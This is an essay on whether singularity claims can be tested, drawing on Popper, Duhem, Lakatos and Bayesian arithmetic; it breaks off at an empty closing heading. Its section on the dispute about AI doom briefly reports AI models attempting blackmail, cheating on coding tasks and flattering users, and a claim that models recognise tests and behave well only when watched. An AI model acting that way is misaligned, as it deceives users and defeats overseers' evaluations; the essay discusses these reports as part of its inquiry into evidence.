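# Is the Technological Singularity a Testable Prediction?

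## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a claimed break in human history that would result from accelerating technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). In the best-known version, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and the process repeats. Machines soon surpass human intelligence, and people lose most of their control over what happens on the planet. Supporters treat this as a forecast, and several have put dates on it. Critics call it an article of faith, mock it as "the Rapture for nerds", and doubt that any evidence could change a believer's mind. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because the word has had several meanings almost from the start.

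### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the debate through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the mathematicians behind the modern computer, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gave the idea a single sentence and did not mention a date, a mechanism or intelligent machines.

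The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, though most later writers date the paper to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the date.

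The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out a step that Good had covered only briefly. If humans build a machine more intelligent than any human, it can design better machines than humans can. Since humans designed it, it can design something better than itself, and the same holds for its successor. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced this to two premises, that there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that if there is, there will be AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Writers on the subject call this last stage superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Chalmers acknowledged that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. The argument also requires each round of improvement to be large enough and quick enough, and most objections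 start with this requirement.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its present name and a range of dates. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2003) still thought the range reasonable. At the end of 2026, four years of it remain.

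For Vinge, the singularity was the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any route. Besides AI, he listed computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, but argued that without superhuman minds there would be only "a glut of technical riches". He was also more specific than most later advocates about what would happen if he were right or wrong. If he were right, automation would take over higher and higher level jobs. If he were wrong, engineers would fail to automate the design of better hardware, and hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

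The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His earlier essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defines the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil predicts a singularity in 2045 mainly by extending historical trends, whereas Good reasoned from what a machine could do.

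### A quantity, its acceleration and a break

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine uses of the word "singularity". One nearly contradicts the rest, because it places the singularity at the moment when technological change stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a common form for singularity claims, which he takes from a volume of essays edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis in this form specifies a quantity and predicts that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

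Authors differ on what the quantity is. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found them using intelligence (Good), computations per second for a fixed sum of money (Kurzweil), economic growth, and the flow of energy through a system. Thorstad examines claims about the general intelligence of AI systems that undergo recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI. The choice matters because anyone can look up the price of computation, but general intelligence has no agreed unit, and some philosophers doubt that it is a single thing.

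"Discontinuity" here means a turning point after which the human situation differs in kind. Smooth change could lead to it, without a jump in a graph. Eden notes that some accounts give the transition a few hours and others spread it over decades. For Thorstad, the turning point comes when humanity's fate rests with artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. These agents would be able to make humans extinct or irrelevant or, if all goes well, to copy human minds into digital form.

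### How fast is accelerating?

The middle part of the form is ambiguous, because "accelerating" can mean that a quantity adds more units each year or that its percentage growth rate rises. Exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense, since its percentage rate is constant and its doubling time stays fixed. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years.

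Hyperbolic growth is a different thing. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, so the percentage rate itself keeps rising. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the standard way of writing both. In Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, A stands for the capability of an AI system, k is a constant, and the speed of improvement is

dA/dt = kAʳ

The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If r equals 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, and capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed, and the curve has a finite-time singularity, meaning that capability passes every finite value before a definite date.

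If each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. The idea goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, but the familiar numbers come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on AI risk, who gave them in a 1996 mailing-list post and again in an article that year. In his example, engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and AI programs do that engineering while running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

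| Years since AI took over the work | Speed if the doubling time stays at two years | Speed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | beyond any finite value |

In this calculation, the programs become faster but not more intelligent, which is why Chalmers distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and treats the two as logically independent.

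Solomonoff's own model is less tidy, and it has money in it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts the clock once machines with roughly human problem-solving ability exist and are cheap enough to buy in bulk. Let c be the effective size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Machines join it at a rate that depends on R, the yearly spending, and on how much computing power a dollar buys. That computing power in turn improves at a percentage rate proportional to c, set so that the original community alone would double it every four years. Put together, these assumptions give

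dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, with a = 0.1733

Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If R is 1, enough to buy the equivalent of a second human community in one year at starting prices, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth, twenty-one and a half. So cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. As long as the equations hold, the feedback affects the timing far more than the money does once the loop closes.

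Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100 over the eleven years. Most proponents don't expect infinite growth either. Sandberg found that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it will happen. The serious claim is that a hyperbola could describe progress well over a large range of capabilities before some limit slows it. The laws of physics do rule out infinite speed, but this refutes very little that anyone has defended. Everything Good and Vinge described could still happen if the limit were far enough above the human level.

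Growth can even outrun every exponential without a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's equations, as Sandberg reconstructs them, produce a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but knowledge is finite on every date. The best-known singularity forecast therefore comes with mathematics in which nothing goes to infinity at all. (Sandberg adds that this depends on computing resources growing at their own steady pace. If knowledge sped them up too, the infinity would come back.)

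### Three versions that people run together

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, complained that people conflated three distinct ideas. Each idea has a modest form and a strong one.

The accelerating change version of the singularity claim comes from Kurzweil and, in a looser form, von Neumann. In this version, technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, progress also follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

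Good's mechanism for the singularity is the intelligence explosion. In its modest form, minds that improve minds create a feedback loop. In its strong form, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits a physical limit.

Vinge's version is the prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon" after the boundary around a black hole that nothing inside can cross. The modest form holds that a world with smarter-than-human minds will be far stranger than most science fiction. The strong form holds that it will be absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind would do requires being at least as smart, just as predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue would move requires playing as well as Deep Blue.

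Yudkowsky observed that the modest forms support one another, while the strong forms tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the long-observed doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years, through the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. That forecast contradicts the strong prediction horizon, under which no such forecast is possible, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress stops following the old curve as soon as faster minds take over the work.

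Someone can accept parts of the singularity claim without accepting all of it. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but sees no break, because on a cosmic scale the step would matter no more than earlier rises in complexity. A break is also possible without acceleration. Sandberg describes a case, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. People hardly notice it while it is far below their own level, so the change looks sudden when it crosses the narrow human range and keeps going. A prediction horizon can also arise without the other elements. Sandberg cites a model by Hamacher, involving no superhuman intelligence, in which ordinary supply and demand turn chaotic and small uncertainties grow until forecasting fails. Thorstad, one of the firmest critics, grants for the sake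 of argument that AI may approach human intelligence but rejects the long run of accelerating growth that is supposed to follow.

These combinations matter because evidence for one version may have no bearing on another. Sandberg thought that historical growth data could probably neither support nor undermine the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon, since neither version requires the process to have started yet. A century of smooth growth curves would support Kurzweil's version but leave Good's largely unaffected. Vinge's range of dates ends in 2030, so that prediction can fail, but his claim that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards has no deadline. Eden (2010), in a list of questions for a conference session in Munich, asked what empirical content the singularity hypothesis has and whether anyone could refute it. Asking this of each version separately would help identify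 which ones could turn out to be wrong.

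## What would make the claim testable

The most common complaint against singularity forecasts is that a missed date doesn't count against the forecaster. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Larson (2021) made this complaint about writers such as Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly, who treat machine intelligence as the next stage in technology's more or less automatic evolution. Larson objected that "the story is not testable; we just have to wait around and see", and that if the predicted year proves wrong, the forecaster can name another a few decades later. He concluded that the idea is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could contradict it, and therefore unscientific, but he wrote that he was not calling true AI impossible.

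Someone could believe in the singularity for a lifetime, whatever happened, by combining movable dates with three other arguments. The first is that fast progress confirms the acceleration while slow progress is just the early part of the curve, since an exponential looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on it. The second is Vinge's prediction horizon, which rules out detailed predictions about the world after the singularity, so there are none to check. The third is that the event might kill everyone, in which case nobody would be left to check the prediction.

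How testable the singularity is depends on the specific claim. Someone might claim that a singularity will happen some day, that it will happen by 2045, that progress will accelerate uncontrollably if AI can do AI research, or that there is a 30 percent chance of a singularity by 2035. Evidence bears on these four claims in quite different ways.

### "Some day"

Larson's standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory has to rule something out. He later contrasted Einstein with the followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein would have been wrong if astronomers observing the solar eclipse of 1919 had found that starlight passing the sun did not bend as he had calculated. Adler's followers took no such risk, because they could use feelings of inferiority to explain both why one man pushes a child into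 the water and why another dives in to save the child.

Popper also pointed out an asymmetry. One occurrence would verify the claim that something will happen some day, but no number of uneventful years could refute it, because another year always follows. The reverse is true of the claim that it will never happen, which could be refuted but not verified. By Popper's standard, then, only the sceptic who says the singularity will never happen has made a scientific claim.

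The philosopher of religion John Hick used the same asymmetry to defend Christianity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)*, he was answering the logical positivists, who held that a sentence about the world has meaning only if experience could in principle verify it. Hick (1960), in *Theology and Verification*, accepted that demand for the sake of argument and replied that belief in an afterlife meets it. The belief can be verified if it is true but cannot be falsified if it is false, because people who survive death will know that they have, whereas if there is no afterlife, nobody will be there to find out.

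Hick's other example was the proposition that three sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. Calculation might one day verify it but could never refute it, because the digits do not end. Such a run begins at the 1,589th decimal place, and a computer calculation had gone past that point in 1949, though Hick thought that nobody had yet found one.

Hick also told a parable about two men walking along the same road. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City, the other that it leads nowhere. They expect the same things along the way, so only the end of the road will show which of them was right. Believers and sceptics about the singularity are in the same situation if the prediction is only that it will happen "some day". But most of them also have expectations about what will happen before then. Vinge, for example, expected automation to move into higher and higher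 level jobs, and a sceptic can expect otherwise. When they disagree about these earlier developments, they can begin to settle the matter without waiting to see whether the singularity happens.

The parallel also fails in a way that weakens the believer's case. Hick considered whether a geologist's prediction that ice will cover the earth in 15 million years would be verified if humanity had died out before the ice came. He thought that usage allowed either answer, but chose to count only verification in which people take part. By that definition, the prediction that a singularity will "some day" end in human extinction can't be refuted, and it can't be confirmed either, because nobody would be left to confirm it.

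Hick wanted to show only that religious claims are factual, which is less than Larson demands. A claim that something will happen "some day" can be meaningful, and true or false, without being scientifically testable. Popper thought that untestable ideas could still be valuable. His favourite example was atomism, which philosophers held for centuries as pure speculation before physicists made it specific enough to test.

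The claim that "a break in human history will come some day" is verifiable only if people can say beforehand what would count as the break. Kai Nielsen (1963) made a similar argument about religion in *Eschatological Verification*. Hick had said that believers would recognise the fulfilment of God's purpose when they experienced it. Nielsen answered that they could do so only if they already knew what it would be for God to have a purpose, which was what Hick was trying to explain.

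An existence claim can become testable when someone combines it with a theory that implies where to look. In the early 1920s, the claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists was, on its own, as hard to refute as the claim that a singularity will happen some day. But Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that the element would resemble zirconium, so chemists searched zirconium ores and in 1923 announced that they had found it. If a thorough search had found nothing, that would have been evidence against Bohr's theory.

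### "By 2045"

A deadline removes the asymmetry. If 2045 ends without a singularity, Kurzweil's prediction that it will come by then is false, and no later event can make it true. Larson's charge applies to a person who makes such a prediction and then replaces it, not to the prediction itself.

A date alone adds little, though. The philosopher Larry Laudan complained in 1983 that Popper's criterion counts any crank who makes a definite false statement as scientific. A prediction that the singularity will come next Tuesday would meet it. A date is interesting because of the theory behind it, but a missed date seldom refutes the theory.

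The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906. Nobody can draw an observable prediction from a hypothesis alone. It takes further premises, or auxiliary assumptions, about the instruments, the surroundings and everything else that might interfere. With H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation, the reasoning has the form

(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O

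If O does not appear, we can deduce that at least one item in the brackets is false, but not which one. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that a person can hold on to any statement by making big enough changes to their other beliefs.

Predicting a singularity by 2045 from accelerating technology requires many assumptions. Computing has to keep getting cheaper at roughly the old rate. Cheap computing, with the right software, has to be enough to produce intelligence. No war, depression or government ban can interrupt the work. If 2045 passes without a singularity, a defender can keep the hypothesis by blaming the failure of any of these assumptions, and might be right.

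Astronomers have made this move with opposite results. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury was also straying from its calculated path, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

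Blaming an auxiliary assumption is therefore not wrong in itself. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher and critical follower of Popper, proposed in 1970 that we judge a series of revisions to a theory instead of a single failed prediction. A revision is progressive if it leads to predictions that the old version did not, and some of them come true. It is degenerating if it only accommodates what people already know. Proposing Neptune was progressive because Le Verrier told observers where to point the telescope. Proposing Vulcan also led to new predictions, but none came true.

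Suppose that in 2046 a believer explains the missed date by saying that the world ran short of electricity. If the believer only moves the date to 2070, the revision is degenerating. The believer could instead infer that progress must have kept to the old curve wherever power was plentiful, and that it will return to the curve within five years of the shortage ending. Other people can check both claims, and if they hold, the later date is somewhat more credible. Larson's charge is strongest against forecasters who change only the date.

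Lakatos's test also has a weakness, because he accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. Paul Feyerabend replied that such a standard has no force without a time limit. If supporters may always wait longer for the recovery, "this programme will succeed" is again a prediction with no deadline.

AI research is an example. Larson recalls with some approval that Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the field's best-known philosophical critic, dismissed it as a degenerating programme. Larson wrote in 2021 that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, was too hard for AI. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. It is unclear whether this vindicates the programme Dreyfus attacked, because his main target was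 AI built from hand-written rules, and the recovery came from neural networks, which learn from data. A programme can seem to be failing or succeeding depending on where one draws its boundary, and the same is true of a singularity forecast whose author has switched from one route to another.

### A dispute about doom

A dispute over a related claim shows how hard these distinctions are to apply. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will acquire alien goals, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this was closer to theology than to science. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they note at the start that their critics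 expect this work to destroy the world. Their target is also narrower than the singularity, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still expect an intelligence explosion, but with friendlier machines than Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory with consequences for the AI systems people already have, and called a theory with none "functionally unfalsifiable". They did not ask to see a hostile superintelligence. They also distinguished being unfalsifiable from being wrong. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because it at least starts from observations, however badly interpreted. They objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had foreseen neither language models nor how easily companies would get those models to behave in a friendly way, and had then declared each new finding compatible with what they had said all along.

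Barnett and colleagues also wrote that the theory would most naturally lead one to expect that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. This is consistent with their main complaint, that the theory is unfalsifiable, if the two are read together as a charge that the natural version of the theory failed and its supporters retreated to one that no evidence could count against. Without that reading, the complaints would seem to conflict, since evidence can't count against an unfalsifiable theory.

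The most detailed reply is *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, in which a writer who signs as S.K. goes through the essay almost line by line. S.K. explains the missing plots by arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. In Duhem's terms, S.K. rejects the auxiliary assumption that a system with hostile goals would show them before it could act on them. This is reasonable, but it removes the most obvious way in which today's systems could count against the theory. To be progressive in Lakatos's sense, the reply would have to make a new prediction, perhaps that models behave worse when they believe they could succeed. But S.K. adds that current models can probably tell when someone is testing them. If every well-behaved model may have seen through the test, that prediction can't be tested either.

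The two sides also disagreed about the positive evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including attempting blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. They attributed this behaviour to alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues saw familiar human vices. S.K. replied that GPT-4o and some Claude models had a fixation on spirals, which hardly any human shares. Nobody had specified beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human, so each side could cite the same list as evidence for its view.

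When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, some commenters rejected the demand for empirical evidence. One wrote that if a future technology logically implies a risk, it is silly to object that no data show it yet, because the risky behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The same commenter complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in the laboratory, critics dismiss it as artificial. That complaint is fair, since sceptics can shield their position from evidence just as believers can. The main argument is weaker, because a valid deduction makes its conclusion only as certain as its premises, and a premise about what training does to a neural network is a factual claim that needs evidence.

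### "If AI can do AI research, progress will run away"

This sentence has no date, but it may still be the best of the four by Popper's standards. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished trends from laws. A law describes what happens whenever and wherever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. Population growth may persist for centuries and still reverse within a decade, because it depends on conditions that can change. Popper accepted explaining a trend by laws and conditions, and expecting it to last as long as those conditions do. He objected to forgetting the conditions and projecting the trend as if it were a law.

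Perone applied this critique to Kurzweil in 2017 in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, objecting to futurists' claim that their predictions are scientific, not to the predictions themselves. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a trend in Popper's sense, not a law. A forecaster who extends it to 2045 must also argue that the conditions behind it will last.

Popper's broader argument against such dates is that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. Singularity dates depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. A defender can answer that engineers anticipated cheaper computing for decades without knowing which inventions would bring it about. But they were predicting a measured quantity, the price of computation.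 Their success is less help in predicting the step from cheap computation to superhuman intelligence, which may require an idea that nobody has had.

Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, is a law-like conditional claim. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, a runaway follows. One clear case of such a machine without a runaway would refute the claim. Until such a machine exists, the claim is untested, so neither missed dates nor years of waiting count as evidence for or against it.

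Larson denied that the singularity has this kind of backing, contrasting it with the atomic bomb. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms, and within about a day Leo Szilard had worked out how a chain reaction could do it. Larson argued that chain reactions grew out of testable theories, whereas "mind power evolving out of technology" does not. The history of the bomb also shows what a testable version of the singularity claim would need. In 1939 physicists measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. The reaction grows if the neutrons from each split cause, on average, more than one further split, and dies out if they cause fewer. Physicists could study this average years before anyone set off a bomb. Yudkowsky's comparison of the intelligence explosion to a chain reaction, and the exponent r in Ord's equation, point to a similar number, the amount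 of further improvement that each improvement in AI makes possible. If researchers can measure it while AI is still weak, they can learn whether the mechanism works without waiting for the singularity.

Larson himself offered evidence against the mechanism. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet nobody can design a smarter version of themselves, so there is no reason to expect a machine of the same intelligence to do better. This works against the careless version of the argument, in which reaching the human level is enough by itself. It has less force against Good's version, which requires a machine better at design than any person. Engineers can also inspect and alter a program in ways that nobody can alter a brain. But if people's failure to design smarter versions of themselves counts as evidence at all, then the conditional claim is open to evidence, and Larson's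 verdict of "unfalsifiable" applies only to the story about technology evolving by itself.

The sentence is still too vague to test. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so whether "AI can do AI research" is already true depends on how strictly it is read. If no runaway follows, a believer can always say that AI is not really doing research yet. "Run away" is also vague, since it could mean growth faster than any exponential or merely faster than last year's. The claim becomes falsifiable once its supporters say how much of the work AI must do, which quantity should then accelerate, and how soon.

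### "30 percent by 2035"

A forecast with a probability below 100 percent rules nothing out. If 2035 ends without a singularity, the forecaster can say that this was always the more likely outcome, and a singularity would also be consistent with the forecast. On a strict reading of Popper, no single outcome can falsify the forecast. Evidence can still make it more or less credible, and the size of that change can be calculated.

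Start with a believer who in 1993, the year of Vinge's talk, gives 80 percent to a singularity coming at some time and 20 percent to its never coming. Suppose the believer spreads the 80 percent evenly over the following hundred years. By the end of 2026, 34 of those years have passed without the event. The part of the 80 percent that lay in those years is gone, and 0.80 × 0.66 = 0.528 is left. The 20 percent for "never" is intact, because "never" implied exactly what happened. Bayes's rule is to rescale what remains so that it adds up to one:

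0.528 / (0.528 + 0.20) = 0.725

The chance that a singularity ever comes has fallen from 80 percent to about 73. A bolder believer, who packs the whole 80 percent into the 25 years from the start of 2005 to the start of 2030, has lost 22 of them. Only 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.096 is left, and the chance falls to about 32 percent. (Counting 2030 as a 26th year, as Vinge's wording allows, gives 38 percent.)

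| Where the initial 80 percent lies | Share of the period gone by the end of 2026 | Chance that a singularity ever comes |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over 10,000 years from 1993 | 0.3% | 79.9% |
| Spread over 100 years from 1993 | 34% | 73% |
| Spread over 2005 to 2030 | 88% | 32% |

The longer the period a forecast allows, the less each year without a singularity counts against it, and with no time limit, such years don't count against it at all. Someone who allows ten thousand years therefore has little reason yet to doubt the forecast, which is almost as hard to test as "some day". A forecast with a narrower window is more likely to fail, so it would deserve more credit if the singularity came on time.

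The same arithmetic distinguishes an honest change of date from the kind Larson described. Suppose a believer in 1993 had put 40 percent on the narrow range, 40 percent on the whole century and 20 percent on "never". By the end of 2026, the narrow forecast would be down to about 9 percent, and most of the remaining probability of a singularity would lie in later dates. This shift is legitimate because the later dates had a share of the probability from the start. The believer's total probability of a singularity has also fallen, from 80 percent to 61. Someone who lets the narrow range run out and then announces a new 80 percent for the next thirty years has not become any less confident after the failed forecast.

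These calculations use only one piece of evidence, that the event has not happened. Other evidence can raise the figure again. If a person thinks the AI progress of recent years is three times as likely in a world where a singularity is coming as in one where it never comes, the bold believer's 32 percent rises to 59. Most of the disagreement is about that factor. A sceptic may put it at one, which leaves the figure at 32 percent. It helps if both sides commit to a factor before they see the data.

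A forecaster who gives the probability of a singularity by a certain date should update it as that date approaches. Suppose the forecast at the end of 2026 is "30 percent by 2035." If the chance is the same each year, it is a little under 4 percent annually. By the end of 2031, with four years left and no singularity, the forecast should have dropped to about 15 percent. A forecaster who still says 30 percent should explain what has made the event more likely, and outsiders can check whether that explanation refers to anything observable.

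A singularity by 2036 would separate two forecasters more clearly than its absence would. Compare this forecaster, who said 30 percent, with a sceptic who said 3 percent. If a singularity has come, the result favours the forecaster by ten to one. If none has come, which both thought more likely, the result favours the sceptic by only 97 to 70, or about 1.4 to one. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand would then move from 50 to 58 percent confidence in the sceptic. A weaker form of Popper's asymmetry therefore holds for probabilistic forecasts.

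In other fields, long records make probabilities testable. It rains on about three in ten of the days to which a good weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses John Graunt as its standard of comparison. Graunt, a London merchant, worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone could repeat his sums from the same records. There is no such record for the singularity, or for human extinction, which is what *Not Even Wrong* is actually about. A single probability for one unprecedented event therefore can't be checked this way. The nearest substitute is the forecaster's record on smaller questions that are settled sooner, provided the forecaster's view of the singularity really implies answers to them.

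Every calculation here also depends on people being able to look back over a year and agree that no singularity occurred in it. For "30 percent by 2035" to be testable even by degrees, the forecaster needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for which observation would settle the forecast.

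## How anyone would know it had happened

A resolution criterion works if an honest believer and an honest sceptic, given the same evidence, would agree on whether the event had occurred. Writers on the singularity have suggested several events as criteria: human affairs becoming unpredictable, a machine outdoing people at all intellectual work, AI research running without people, or world output growing faster than some stated rate, such as 30 percent a year. All of these leave room for honest disagreement, some much more than others.

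### Four candidate endpoints

Unpredictability is the hardest to use, because it depends on who is predicting, as with Deep Blue, and when. Eden treats the event horizon of a black hole as the central metaphor for the break, but physicists can calculate where an event horizon lies, while a prediction horizon moves with the person looking. Someone living through the change may find next year fairly easy to foresee, even if people thirty years earlier could not have imagined it.

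People are also already bad at predicting the future, so a believer would have to show that forecasting had got worse. One way might be to ask forecasters similar five-year questions every year and find that their answers had become no better than guesses. Even such a decline might have an ordinary cause, such as a war.

Nobody has agreed on what "all intellectual work" includes. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said AI is "already superhuman at many things" and that we are therefore in the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and judged that current systems can do at most two. Musk and Marcus could agree about what any particular system can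 do and still reach different conclusions, because Musk is counting the successes and Marcus the gaps. Good's definition favours Marcus because it covers all the intellectual activities of any person.

A machine near the top of the human range is also hard to grade. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers by AI models that had been marked wrong on physics benchmarks. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reported that only 12 were genuine physics errors by the model. Most of the problems came from faulty questions, reference answers and marking. If experts make this many mistakes when they mark problems with known answers, they will find it even harder to certify a machine that is better than they are.

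Axios reported in August 2026 that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, so by that description AI was not yet doing research without people. But it is unclear which of these jobs people would have to stop doing for AI to reach that point. A company might keep people approving experiments for legal reasons long after their approval had stopped affecting anything. Another might remove its last researcher and find that progress slowed drastically. The singularity depends on whether progress would keep its pace without people, and outsiders can't easily check that because most of the evidence is inside a few companies.

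One advantage of using world output is that statisticians measure it. Growth of 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate, would double output every 2.6 years and multiply it almost fourteenfold in a decade. Observers who agreed on a data source and an inflation adjustment would seldom disagree about whether such growth had happened.

People who agreed that growth had passed the threshold could still disagree about whether a singularity had happened. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 because new offshore oil production had begun. The whole world is unlikely to get a similar windfall, but if a catastrophe halved world output and the survivors rebuilt it in two years, growth would average 41 percent a year. AI could also transform the world without growth reaching the threshold. Output statistics mostly count what people pay for, so an AI that cured most diseases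 cheaply might barely raise them. Shortages of power or land could hold growth to 10 percent even if machines made every important decision.

### Watching from inside and outside

A more basic worry is that an intelligence explosion might be unnoticeable. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagined a simulated world of software minds, whom he called insiders, watched by ordinary humans, whom he called outsiders. If the computers running this world kept getting faster, and everything in it sped up at the same rate, the insiders would notice no change. With a thousandfold speed-up, a thousand years of their history would fit into one of ours. They could detect the speed-up only by observing the outside world, where everything would seem to have almost stopped.

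Outsiders would notice the acceleration at first. They could record what the insiders did and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind until their recording equipment could no longer keep up. After that they could measure only coarse physical properties. Hutter also argued from information theory that the outsiders might see only noise where the insiders were living. Perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, and an advanced software society would have good reasons to compress what it stores. He asked whether an intelligence explosion has actually happened if neither group experiences one.

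This is a limited problem for testability, because insiders would miss a speed-up only if everything around them sped up equally. AI systems that do research today depend on chip factories, power stations and human customers, none of which speed up along with them, so both insiders and outsiders could measure the change against these. Hutter also expected outsiders to see thinking get faster, and possibly more intelligent, up to a point. He thought that if the computers grew by converting more and more matter, humans would soon be competing with them for resources, which everyone would notice.

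Outsiders could easily miss the difference between faster minds and more intelligent ones. A speed explosion alone could therefore meet a criterion based on the speed of progress, without the rise in intelligence that Good described.

### Milestones that AI has passed

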